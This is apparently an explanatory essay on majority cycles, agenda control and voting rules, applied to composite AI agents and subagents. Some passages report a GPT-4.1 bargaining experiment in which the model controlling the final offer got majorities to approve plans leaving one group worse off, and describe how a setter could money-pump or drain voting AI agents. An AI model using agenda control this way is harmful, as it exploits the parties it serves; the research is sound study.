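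The experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides unusually clear evidence of majority cycles among real raters. Two groups of five professional designers compared images from four models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Between 6% and 15% of prompts produced a majority cycle, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected from random rankings. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any individual designer's choices, so these cycles came from combining the designers' preferences.

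Yet the cycles may be too unstable for an agenda setter to rely on. The designers split three to two on nearly half of the pairs, so one designer changing their mind would reverse the result for any of those pairs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers broadly shared a weak common ranking, with individual variation, rather than belonging to camps with opposing tastes.

How often researchers find cycles also depends on what they compare. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures, such as accuracy, speed and output length, as voters choosing between models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. This count is generous because a subject qualified if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models, one of which was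 clearly the best. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, although the votes overall didn't fit a consistent ranking.

A cycle in the training data doesn't necessarily produce a cycle in the trained model's choices. A reward model gives each response a single score, so an agent that always chose the higher-scoring response would be consistent, but it would go against the majority on at least one pair in each cycle. Methods that keep the pairwise preferences can instead choose by lottery, as *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does when evaluating AI agents.

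### A committee with a budget

Suppose a company gives three AI agents a shared budget and tells one to cut costs, one to speed up deliveries and one to keep customers happy. The agents vote on each proposal, and a plan stays in force until a majority replaces it. A supplier, or one of the agents, makes all the proposals. This committee meets all five conditions. If its preferences contained a cycle, the supplier could use the money pump on it by charging a small fee for each change of contract. If a majority could also take the third agent's share, the supplier could drain the budget, as with the common fund in the earlier example.

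Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an agenda setter leads voting language models round a majority cycle. The closest experiment is in Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each trying to get the best result for its own group. One representative heard suggestions from the other two and chose one of eight plans as the final offer, then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a known fallback payment.

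In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, but one plan would have made all three better off than the fallback. Fuad Ali played each of these games twice under majority rule, with different amounts of communication between the representatives. The final offer passed in 15 of the 24 cases, and in all 15 it left one group worse off than the fallback. So a language model that controls the final offer can get a majority to approve something that harms the remaining member. But each case had only one binding vote, so the model couldn't use a cycle or charge the voters repeatedly.

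In later games, Fuad Ali used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and required all three representatives to agree. Representatives rejected all 83 offers that would have reduced their own group's points, and all 37 offers that would have helped everyone passed. An agenda setter needs this kind of predictable voting.

The model was much worse at setting the agenda. In one set of 60 games, it could see everyone's payments and knew that it needed three votes. Two of the four plans would have helped everyone, but it got an agreement in only six games. When it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it got 31 agreements. An agenda setter that can't work out which offers will pass would struggle to plan a sequence of votes around a cycle, although a more capable model or a simple program could count the likely votes for each offer.

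Researchers have also begun to test whether models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives a model a set of preferences and a voting rule, and checks whether it can find a dishonest ballot that gets it a better result. This tests the voter's skill rather than the agenda setter's power, but a setter would need to know whether the agents vote sincerely or look ahead.

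A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could give three models payments that match the rankings in the four-option example, have a program propose y, x and w in turn, and then offer to return the group to z for a fee. Changing what the models know about later votes would show whether they accept the offers only because they don't see where the votes are leading. Repeating the votes with the options in a different order, and without discussion, would rule out order effects and copying.

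### Whether a single network contains voters

A single language model might also have parts with different preferences, but researchers know very little about this. The best evidence so far comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which had seven open models choose between pairs of items. Two of the four tasks were factual, comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

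The choices were often inconsistent. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models and tasks, Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when they kept the wording and order the same.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that combines up to five rankings, each consistent apart from random variation. In most cases, it predicted choices it had not been fitted to at least as well as a single ranking did. For a given task, some language models seemed to require only one ranking, while others required four or five. They call this view of a language model a "parliament of thoughts".

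Chawla and colleagues don't claim that the rankings correspond to anything inside the network, and some of the rankings don't look much like preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver rather than disagreement between subagents. The researchers also can't rule out that the models' errors on related items are linked, which could produce similar patterns. They suggest looking for signs of the rankings in the models' written reasoning and internal activity.

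In the fitted model, each answer comes from one ranking chosen at random, so even if the rankings were real, the answers wouldn't be decided by a vote. A language model that contained the three rankings from the eating, sleeping and playing example, all equally likely, would accept each trade in the cycle two times in three. An exploiter who could repeat refused offers would need an average of 4.5 offers to complete the cycle.

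Taking the most common of several answers would make this worse. With nine sampled answers, the system would accept each trade about 86% of the time, and with 101 it would almost always accept. Voting over samples is safe for a single factual question, but if a model did contain conflicting rankings, voting on a series of trades would turn those rankings into a majority cycle.

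## Rules that prevent exploitation, and what each gives up

A composite agent whose parts vote can protect itself from a money pump by restricting which proposals come to a vote, requiring larger majorities, or ranking all the options together instead of voting on pairs. Each method stops some agenda setters, but none stops every kind of manipulation, and most make the group give up changes that a majority wants.

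### Voting on one issue at a time

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that legislatures can reach stable decisions by dividing them among committees. Each committee has its own subject and amendments must keep to it, so a vote usually changes policy on only one issue. The options in each vote then lie on a line, and the median member's position beats every other position on it.

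In the triangle example, the members' ideal points are (2, 3.46), (0, 0) and (4, 0). The median first coordinate is 2 and the median second coordinate is 0, so a group that votes on one coordinate at a time settles at (2, 0), whichever coordinate it takes first. A proposal passes only if it brings a coordinate closer to its median, so the votes cannot cycle.

The rule also blocks improvements that need two changes at once. Members 1 and 3 both prefer (3, 0.5) to (2, 0), but a majority would reject either change on its own. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains that separate votes give members no reason to vote dishonestly if their view of one issue doesn't depend on the others, but that the result can be Pareto-dominated. In Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, for example, selfish members would reject all three proposals and get nothing, although passing all three would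 give each member two points.

Someone also has to decide what the issues are. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, imagine a university department that is hiring. It could vote on the new colleague's seniority and then on whether they should do theoretical or empirical work, or on their politics and then on whether they should study applied problems or classic big questions. Both pairs of issues might describe the candidates equally well but lead to different choices. In the triangle, turning the two axes by 45 degrees moves the outcome from (2, 0) to (2, 2).

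This power is limited, because Feld and Grofman prove that if the dimensions are at right angles, the outcome is always within √m yolk radii of the yolk's centre, where m is the number of dimensions. In the triangle, that is 1.63 units. The method also selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When there isn't, Feld and Grofman suggest that members will probably not notice that other options would beat the result, because those options differ from it in several ways at once. But a group can't always choose the dimensions by voting on them, because with three voters, the outcomes that different choices produce also form a majority cycle.

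### Keeping a record of past choices

A ban on returning to options the group has given up stops a setter from selling the group the same option twice, but in the four-option example it leaves the group stuck at w. A setter can also evade the ban easily by offering z minus one cent, which counts as a new option. The ban doesn't prevent the upfront pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* either, because the exploiter collects the fee on the first trade and the agent never returns to an option it gave up.

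The stricter rule that Miller and colleagues studied works better. It requires a proposal to beat the default and every other option the group has adopted so far. In the common-fund example, three members have $30 each and the setter takes $87 in three votes. Under the stricter rule, any division the group adopts must leave at least two members with more than $30, so the setter always gets less than $30. With nine members who have $10 each, five must end up with more than $10, which limits the setter to less than $40. In the spatial model, the outcome can be at most 2r farther from the centre than the default, because it has to beat the default directly.

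So the rule limits the damage without preventing it. The outvoted minority can still lose everything, and the order of proposals still matters. The group also has to turn down changes it wants. Once it has moved from z to y, it must refuse x, although a majority prefers x to y. The protection lasts only as long as the record, so a setter who can start a new agenda with a clean record can take another $30.

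### Sharing the right to propose

A setter who leads the group to w has to be the only one who can make proposals. If any member could propose z at that point, all three would vote for it.

Picking proposals at random also weakens the setter. Suppose the members of the four-option group vote sincerely, and before each vote a computer randomly picks one of the three options that are not in force. Only y beats z, only x beats y, w and z both beat x, and y and z both beat w. In the long run, the group spends 40% of its time at y, 30% at z, 20% at x and 10% at w. It is rarely at w, which every member thinks is worse than z, but about 43% of proposals pass, so if each change uses resources, the group will keep losing them.

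In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) designs a procedure that needs only one vote. Each member first chooses to make a proposal or to vote, and can't do both. If several members make proposals, a random draw selects two of the proposals, and the members who chose to vote decide between them. If only one member makes a proposal, the group adopts it.

When the options lie on a line and the number of members is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member makes a proposal, and the group adopts that member's ideal point. No other member gains by making a proposal, because they would lose their vote and couldn't improve the result. With an even number of members, the vote can end in a tie. This can happen if four members' ideal points are at −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the ends propose theirs. Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter in such cases, and holding a knockout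 among the proposals if there are more than two.

This procedure stops a setter from keeping the Condorcet winner off the agenda. But Gersbach analyses it only for options on a line, where single-peaked preferences already rule out majority cycles.

### Binding plans

When members 1 and 3 look ahead in the three-vote example, they accept w because neither can promise to reject later proposals. A plan to keep z would help them both if they could commit to it. Philosophers call it *resolute choice* when an agent follows a plan only because it had already adopted that plan.

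Many people think resolute choice defeats money-pump arguments. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all.

- The agent follows the plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because its preferences should already include everything it cares about.
- The agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. That concedes that there was something wrong with the original preferences.
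- The plan makes it impossible for the agent to deviate. The agent then has an extra option, tying its own hands, that the original problem didn't include. An exploiter could make that option too expensive.
- The agent has a separate, higher-level preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this belongs among its ordinary preferences.
- The agent's ordinary preferences include sticking to plans or not being exploited. But once the chance to keep the original option for free has gone, caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost.
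- The agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to. This is no help against a cycle, where it prefers each new trade.

These objections are about whether cyclic preferences can be rational. A group that only wants to keep its money can accept that its preferences are flawed and still prevent itself from trading, for instance by putting the money in a trust or running a program that refuses all further trades. An exploiter who can charge the group for taking such a precaution is a problem only if the charge exceeds what the group would otherwise lose.

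Unlike a single person, a group also has to get its members to agree on a plan, and their majority preferences among plans contain the same cycle as their majority preferences among outcomes. For example, members 2 and 3 would vote for a plan to move to y and stop there over a plan to keep z. Binding the group to one plan therefore ends the money pump but leaves power with whoever decides which plans come to a vote.

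For a plan to bind the group, cancelling it must also take more than a simple majority. If the group has agreed to keep z, members 2 and 3, who form a majority, will want to cancel the agreement as soon as someone offers y.

### Requiring more votes

Requiring a larger majority makes cycles harder to build. Each member with a consistent ranking must fail to support at least one step of a cycle, since otherwise they would prefer the starting point to itself. If each step needs q of n votes, at most n − q members can fail to support it, so a cycle must have at least n/(n − q) steps.

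In a group of nine that requires seven votes, for example, a cycle needs at least five steps. No cycle is possible under unanimous consent.

A cycle can't have more steps than there are options, so a group choosing among T options is safe from cycles if it requires votes from more than (T − 1)/T of its members. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that an unbeaten option is guaranteed, whatever the members' rankings, if and only if the group meets this requirement. With three members and four options, a decision needs more than 2.25 votes, so all three members have to agree.

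Greenberg found a similar condition for the spatial model. Suppose the options form a bounded region that includes its edges and has no holes or dents, and members' preferences are continuous and convex, as Euclidean preferences are. If the region has m dimensions, the rule must require votes from more than m/(m + 1) of the members to guarantee an unbeaten option. The table gives the smallest number of votes that meets this condition.

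| Dimensions | 3 members | 9 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 51 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 68 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 76 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 92 |

When options lie on a line, requiring a simple majority for any change guarantees that at least one option can't be beaten. In a plane, a group of three needs unanimity for the same guarantee. If the members' ideal points form a triangle, two votes are too few because, from any point, at least two members can agree on a move that brings them both closer to their ideal points. The same is true of three equal camps at the corners, however large they are, so large groups in a plane still need just over two-thirds.

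Even when a group meets this condition, a setter may be able to lead it around a cycle of other options. When the options are points in a plane, a nine-member group that requires seven votes always has an unbeaten option, but the counting argument doesn't rule out cycles of five or more steps among the other options.

Greenberg's condition covers the worst possible arrangement of members. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that under certain conditions, if passing a proposal takes at least 64% of the vote, none can beat the mean voter's favourite option in any number of dimensions. Roughly, the voters' ideal points must form a single cluster that thins out gradually. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, add that the right threshold produces a unique winner and rules out cycles under such conditions. They also found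 that the procedure for electing the doge of Venice, which dates from 1268, required a majority in line with the formula.

This result is little help to a small composite agent. For three members, 64% rounds up to two votes, which is simple majority rule. Larger groups can also violate the result's conditions. If three equal camps have their ideal points at the corners of the triangle, the mean voter's favourite is the centre, and 67% of the voters will vote to move from there to a point just across one of the sides.

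Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for the group to leave the default. If all three members of the triangle group have to agree, they can't leave any point inside the triangle, even one very close to a corner. Whoever sets the default then has much of the power that the agenda setter had before.

Requiring a larger majority also gives more power to members with unusual views. In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012), a committee chooses between two options and keeps voting until one gets enough votes, although delay leaves members worse off. The median voter effectively decides under a simple majority, and requiring a larger one shifts that power to more extreme voters.

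A narrower veto can avoid some of these drawbacks. The group could decide most things by simple majority but give each member a veto over their own share of a common fund. This would protect the fund but wouldn't stop the move from z to w, which takes nothing from anyone's share.

### Ranking all the options together

An agenda setter can exploit the order of votes only if the group votes in sequence. Members could instead submit full rankings of a fixed list of options, which a formula would combine into one group ranking. If the group then judges every offer by that ranking, it can't cycle.

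The best-known formula is the *Borda count*. With four options, each member's first choice gets three points, the second gets two, the third gets one and the last gets none. In the four-option example, z gets six points, y five, x four and w three, so the group keeps z although a majority prefers y.

The list has to stay the same throughout. If the group ran a new Borda count on just the two options in each offer, the option that more members preferred would always win, as under majority rule, and the cycle would return.

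The Borda count can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner. *Condorcet methods* always choose one when it exists, and differ in how they deal with cycles. One of them, *ranked pairs*, goes through the majority preferences from the largest majority to the smallest, accepting each unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

Suppose four of nine members rank y over z over x, three rank x over y over z, and two rank z over x over y. Then y beats z by seven votes to two, z beats x by six to three, and x beats y by five to four. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and ignores the third, so the group ranks y first, z second and x third. This ranking overrules the five members who prefer x to y, the narrowest of the three majorities.

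Small groups often have majorities of equal size. In the four-option example, ranked pairs first accepts the unanimous preference for z over w, which rules out w. The other five results are all two votes to one, so x, y or z can win, depending on how the group breaks ties.

### Adding up utilities

Rankings don't show how strongly members prefer one option to another. If each member can give every option a utility, the group can choose the option with the highest total utility, perhaps giving some members more weight than others.

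In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this rule. He assumed that the members' and the group's preferences over gambles all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

If every member gets the same expected utility from two gambles, the gambles must be equally good for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Mixing two gambles averages the members' utilities and the group's in the same proportions, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

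The table gives utilities that fit the rankings in the four-option example. The last column multiplies the three utilities together.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 280 |
| y | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| x | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| w | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 162 |

With equal weights, z has the highest total. If member 2's weight doubles, y wins by 26 to 25. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, or how to compare one member's units with another's. Someone has to decide both, and that person can influence every later choice. But no set of positive weights can make w win, because every member gives z a higher utility than w.

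The *Nash product* avoids comparing different members' units of utility. The group chooses the option with the highest product of the members' gains over a *fallback*, which is what they get if they can't agree. If the fallback gives each member a utility of zero, the product is highest for z. Multiplying all of member 2's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so z still wins. The same change would make x win under the simple sum, with 103 points to z's 57.

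Both rules would protect the common fund if each member's utility were their share in dollars. The setter's first proposal leaves two members with $31 each and the third with nothing. The sum of utilities would fall from 90 to 62 and their product from 27,000 to zero, so the group would refuse under either rule.

The division under the Nash product depends heavily on the fallback. If three members are dividing $90 and would get nothing without an agreement, each gets $30. If member 1 could get $30 without an agreement, member 1 gets $50 and the others get $20 each. A member, or an outsider who favours that member, can therefore increase the member's share by changing the fallback.

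Gambles cause another problem. Suppose the hungry part of an agent cares only about eating and the tired part only about sleeping. Each gets a utility of one if it gets what it wants and zero if it doesn't. Either choice gives a Nash product of zero, but tossing a coin gives each part an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. If the coin lands on eating, the product is zero again, and the agent will pay a small fee for another toss. This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the Nash product violates the independence condition. To avoid the money pump, the agent has to treat the first toss as final.

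### Choosing by lottery

The group could also treat a cycle as a tie and let chance decide. A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability so that, when we compare the drawn option with any fixed rival, the expected number of members who prefer the drawn option is at least as high as the expected number who prefer the rival. We can calculate these probabilities from the results of the pairwise votes alone.

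In the four-option example, the maximal lottery gives x, y and z a probability of one-third each and w none. Against x, a draw of z wins by one vote, a draw of y loses by one and a draw of x ties, so the average margin is zero. Likewise, neither y nor z beats the lottery on average. Against w, a draw of z wins by three votes, a draw of y wins by one and a draw of x loses by one, so the lottery wins by one vote on average.

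The order of voting doesn't affect these probabilities, but the members have to accept a decision made by chance. They also have to stop voting after the draw. Otherwise, if the draw selected y, for example, members 1 and 2 would vote to replace it with x, and the cycle could start again.

### Adding, copying and removing options

All these rules assume a fixed list of options, so the person who writes the list may still have a lot of power. The Borda count is especially vulnerable. Without w, options x, y and z tie with three points each. Adding w makes z win, although every member thinks w is worse than z. A setter who wanted x or y to win could likewise add a slightly worse version of that option.

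This happens because the Borda count doesn't meet Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. That can also matter when developers train language models with *direct preference optimization*, a common method that uses people's choices between pairs of responses. According to Stanford, under ideal conditions the method favours responses in line with their Borda scores, measured against the responses the original model tends to give. If the comparisons include too many of some kinds of response, such as long ones, the implied voting rule changes. Whoever selects the comparisons therefore has a power similar to that of someone who adds options to a Borda count.

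Options such as z and w are *clones*, meaning that no member ranks any other option between them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) studies which rules resist them. Under plurality voting, similar candidates can split the vote and lose. The paper's opening example is the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, which the Democrat won with 116,677 votes against 95,519 and 86,923 for two rival Republicans. Under the Borda count, as w shows, a clone can help the option it resembles. Clones of a draft text or an AI model are easy to create, since a slightly altered version may be enough.

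Ranked pairs resists clones if it breaks ties the right way. So does the *single transferable vote*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. Resisting clones means that adding clones of an option doesn't change whether one of them wins, but it doesn't determine which one. In an example from Berker and colleagues, nine of 12 voters prefer one clone to another, but the single transferable vote elects the other. They show that a version of ranked pairs meets a stricter condition that rules this out.

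Maximal lotteries also pass this test in the four-option example, because x, y and z have the same probabilities with or without w. Under a sum of utilities or a Nash product, adding an option can't change the order of the others if their utilities and the fallback stay the same. But it can if members rescale their utilities whenever the list changes, for example by always giving their favourite ten points.

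Removing an option can change the result even when nobody has a clone. In the nine-member example, ranked pairs chooses y, but if the losing option z drops out, x beats y by five votes to four. Berker and colleagues cite a theorem by Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton which implies that this problem is very hard to avoid. If the candidates have their own preferences about who should win, then under any rule that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship, a candidate would sometimes do better by withdrawing.

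### False reports

Members can also manipulate a rule by misreporting their preferences. In the four-option example, member 2 ranks the options x, y, z, w. If everyone reports honestly, the Borda count chooses z, member 2's third choice. If member 2 instead reports y, x, w, z, then y, member 2's second choice, wins with six points, while z gets five, w four and x three.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule has this weakness. Suppose a rule always picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and members can have any rankings. Then either one member is a dictator or some member will sometimes do better by lying. Gibbard's version also covers rules under which members report utilities. Under the simple sum, member 2 could make y win by claiming it was worth 20 instead of 8.

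*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) shows that every Condorcet method is also open to manipulations that a coalition could easily recognise. If more than half of the members agree to rank an option first, it has to win, whatever they really think of it. Members 2 and 3 could do this to get y instead of z. The paper also cites a 1988 result by Hervé Moulin that with four or more options, every Condorcet method can give a voter a better result if they stay away than if they vote honestly.

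Dasgupta and Maskin consider voting rules that treat members and options equally, respect unanimous preferences, meet Arrow's independence condition, always give a decision and can't be manipulated by lying. For any range of possible rankings where some rule meets all these conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. A group that abandons majority rule because of cycles may therefore lose protection against lying that it would have had whenever its members' preferences were single-peaked.

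If the group draws one member at random and follows that member's ranking, nobody has a reason to lie. In the four-option example, this method chooses x, y and z with probability one-third each, as the maximal lottery does. But the group has to draw once and keep to the result, because a new draw for each offer could lead it around the cycle again.

How much this matters to a composite agent depends on whether its subagents can misreport their preferences. If the agent or its designer can read those preferences directly, the agent doesn't need to rely on reports.

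### Pressure from outside

A group that is protected against agenda control may still face outsiders who can bribe or persuade its members. Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that the conditions that protect a committee from an agenda setter also make it safer for outsiders to apply pressure.

In one model, a committee chooses a policy in each period by a series of yes-or-no votes and learns how well that policy works. Members may then change their view of that policy, but they still rank the other policies in the same order. If there is a Condorcet winner in every period, whatever the committee has learned, the agenda never affects the outcome.

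Suppose such a committee would choose policy B, then A, then A again, but an interest group forces it to choose A first. B was the Condorcet winner at the start, so it still beats every other untried policy, and the committee's second choice must be A or B. If it chooses A, the interest group has already had its policy twice. If it chooses B, it has tried A and B once each, just as it would have without interference, so it chooses A in the third period. The interest group gets its policy at least twice either way, so its intervention can't backfire.

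Without a Condorcet winner, an interest group can hurt itself by forcing a committee to try the group's favourite policy early. In an example with three members and three policies, the committee would have tried a different policy once and then chosen the group's favourite in every later period. When the group forces the committee to try the favourite in the first period, the committee then switches permanently to a safe alternative.

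Anesi and Yu conclude that no committee of this kind can be immune to both agenda control and influence by interest groups. They show that an interest group that can already influence one vote need not worry about the long-term effects. They don't show that preventing agenda control makes members easier to bribe or persuade. The result applies to simple majority rule and to amendment agendas with larger majorities, but not to rules that score all the options at once, such as the Borda count.

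The table compares the rules in this section. The scoring rules prevent cycles only while the list of options and the members' reports stay fixed.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on one fixed issue at a time | Cycles, if members judge each issue separately | Blocks improvements that need two changes at once; someone has to define the issues |
| Require each proposal to beat everything adopted so far | Returning to old options; ending at an option that loses to the default | The order of proposals still matters; someone has to protect the record |
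| Pick proposals at random | One setter choosing the whole route | The group may keep paying for changes |
| Bind the group to a plan | Later trades that break the plan | Someone influences which plan wins; the group can't respond to new offers |
| Require a larger majority | Short cycles, and all cycles if the list is short enough | The default survives more often; extreme members gain power |
| Require unanimous consent | All cycles; any change that harms a member | Any member can block a change; whoever sets the default gains power |
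| Borda count | Cycles | Near-copies and false reports can change the winner |
| Ranked pairs | Cycles; the effects of near-copies, with the right tie-breaking | Removing a losing option or lying can change the winner |
| Weighted sum of utilities | Cycles, including among gambles | Needs comparable utilities and agreed weights; members can exaggerate |
| Nash product | Cycles among options without chance; leaving a member with no gain over the fallback when every member could gain | Depends on the fallback; coin tosses must be final |
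| Maximal lottery | Control through the order of votes; choosing a Pareto-dominated option | Leaves the choice to chance; the draw must be final |
| Follow one member drawn at random | False reports; cycles, if the group draws only once | Ignores every other member's preferences |

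## What would lead a composite agent to change its rule

In the four-option example, an agenda setter leads the group from z to w although all three members prefer z to w. Every member would therefore gain from a rule that kept the group at z, but a composite agent that can be exploited will end up with a consistent rule only if something brings the change about. The parts might agree on a new rule or reach consistency by trading votes. Competitors might drive out agents that don't change, or a designer or a training process might change the rule.

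### Contracts between parts with vetoes

*Why Not Subagents?* gives the most detailed argument that subagents will agree to become consistent. In its example, John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. They start with cheese and get three offers, each to replace the current topping with a randomly chosen one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
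| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair would then act like one person who ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

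This could be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy. The solution is to draw lots when they sign, so that each gives up his veto only with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they are as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings John and David don't have. The probabilities balance if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his veto two-thirds of the time.

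| Final topping | Chances in 64 with vetoes | Chances in 64 with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

The contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. A group with no such gaps or cycles in its preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function. So subagents with vetoes have an incentive to fill the gaps until the whole agent acts this way.

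A contract would also help the agent from an earlier section that missed out on $2 because its tired part would have vetoed switching back from sleeping to eating. The tired part could give up that veto before the first offer.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges some weak points in the argument. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both accept. They may also not agree on how to share the gains. The argument also assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later offer as if it were the last.

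### Choosing a rule by majority vote

A contract of this kind can't remove a majority cycle, because the group's preferences have no gaps for it to fill. When three members have strict rankings, a majority prefers one option in every pair. To become consistent, the group has to overrule at least one of those majorities.

Suppose the members of the four-option group vote on which rule to use. The current rule gives them w because of the setter, while one alternative would give them z, another y and a third x. If they judge rules only by these results, they rank the rules as they rank the options. All three would replace the current rule with the one that gives z. But members 2 and 3 would then replace that rule with the one that gives y, and members 1 and 2 would replace that with the one that gives x. Members 1 and 3 prefer the current rule to the one that gives x. A setter who also controls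 votes on the rules can therefore block reform by allowing a vote only on the rule that gives x.

Riker (1982) called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants" in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*. In this example, the members' disagreement about options has become a disagreement about rules.

If changing the rule requires unanimous consent, the members can escape the rule that gives w. Of x, y and z, only z is better than w for every member, so only the rule that gives z can replace the current one. Member 1 can then block any change to the rule that gives y. The members wouldn't unanimously agree to choose x, y or z by lot, because with the utilities in the previous section, member 1 gets 9 from w and would expect only 4.3 from the draw.

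It matters whether a group changes its rules the same way it makes ordinary decisions. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution *self-stable* if a society using it would not vote to change it. In the 2004 published version, they call constitutions that use one voting rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic" and show that for many societies no such constitution is self-stable.

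Even the unanimous agreement on z depends on foresight. Members 2 and 3 will sign only if they expect the current rule to lead to w. If they think only about the setter's first proposal, they expect y, which they both prefer to z. Members who vote sincerely are the easiest to exploit because they don't look ahead, and for that reason they may also see no need for protection until they have already lost.

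### When a majority can gain by committing itself

Members who do look ahead might agree on a plan for future votes instead of changing the rule. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) shows why this often fails under majority rule. In its example, a legislature with three equal groups is considering a moderate reform. If the reform passes, a radical expansion may become possible, and groups B and C would then vote for it. The table gives each group's average payoff when the chance that the expansion becomes possible is one half.

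| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate reform, with no expansion | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Moderate reform, then expansion if possible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without a commitment, groups A and C vote against the moderate reform because they expect to lose from what follows. Groups A and B would gain from a binding promise to stop at the moderate reform. But B and C would prefer a promise to expand it, and A and C would prefer no reform to expansion, so the three plans form a majority cycle.

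Roessler and colleagues consider a group that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions by simple majority, with no member ever indifferent. They prove that if a majority prefers some plan to what the group would do without a commitment, the plan and that default outcome belong to a majority cycle.

Suppose a majority prefers some plan to what the group would do without a commitment. At the last decision where the two differ, a majority would want to depart from the plan, so a majority also prefers a version of the plan with that decision changed. Repeating this for each earlier decision gives a chain of plans, each of which beats the one before. The chain ends with what the group would do without a commitment, and the original plan beats that, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

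The upfront pump is a simple example. The setter proposes w, then x, then y, and voting ends when a proposal passes. Members who look ahead accept w, although all three would be better off if they planned to refuse every proposal and keep z. But members 2 and 3 would change that plan to accept y at the last vote. Members 1 and 2 would then change it to accept x at the second vote, and members 1 and 3 would change it to accept w at the first.

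Commitment can work if one group has the power to choose the plan and a different group has the power to make the later decisions. If plans require unanimity, members 2 and 3 could still pass y in an ordinary vote, but they couldn't make it part of the plan against member 1's wishes.

Roessler and colleagues also consider a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose a plan without knowing which position they will occupy. Suppose each member thought they were equally likely to have any of the three sets of utilities in the previous section. Their expected utility would be 7 from z, 6 from y or w, and 4.3 from x, so all three would choose z. The parts of a composite agent may therefore find it easiest to agree on a rule before they know which options will come up and who will be outvoted.

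### Trading votes

Subagents that can't agree on a rule might still trade votes. Gordon Tullock thought vote trading would make majority cycles disappear. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes a well-known counterexample by William Riker and Steven Brams. In it, three members vote separately on six proposals, each supported by two of them. Without trades, all six pass.

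One proposal is worth 2 to member 2 and −4 to member 3, and another is worth −4 to member 2 and 2 to member 3. If each member withdraws support from the proposal worth 2 to them, both proposals fail and each member gains 2 overall. The other pairs of members can make similar trades. The table shows the members' total payoffs.

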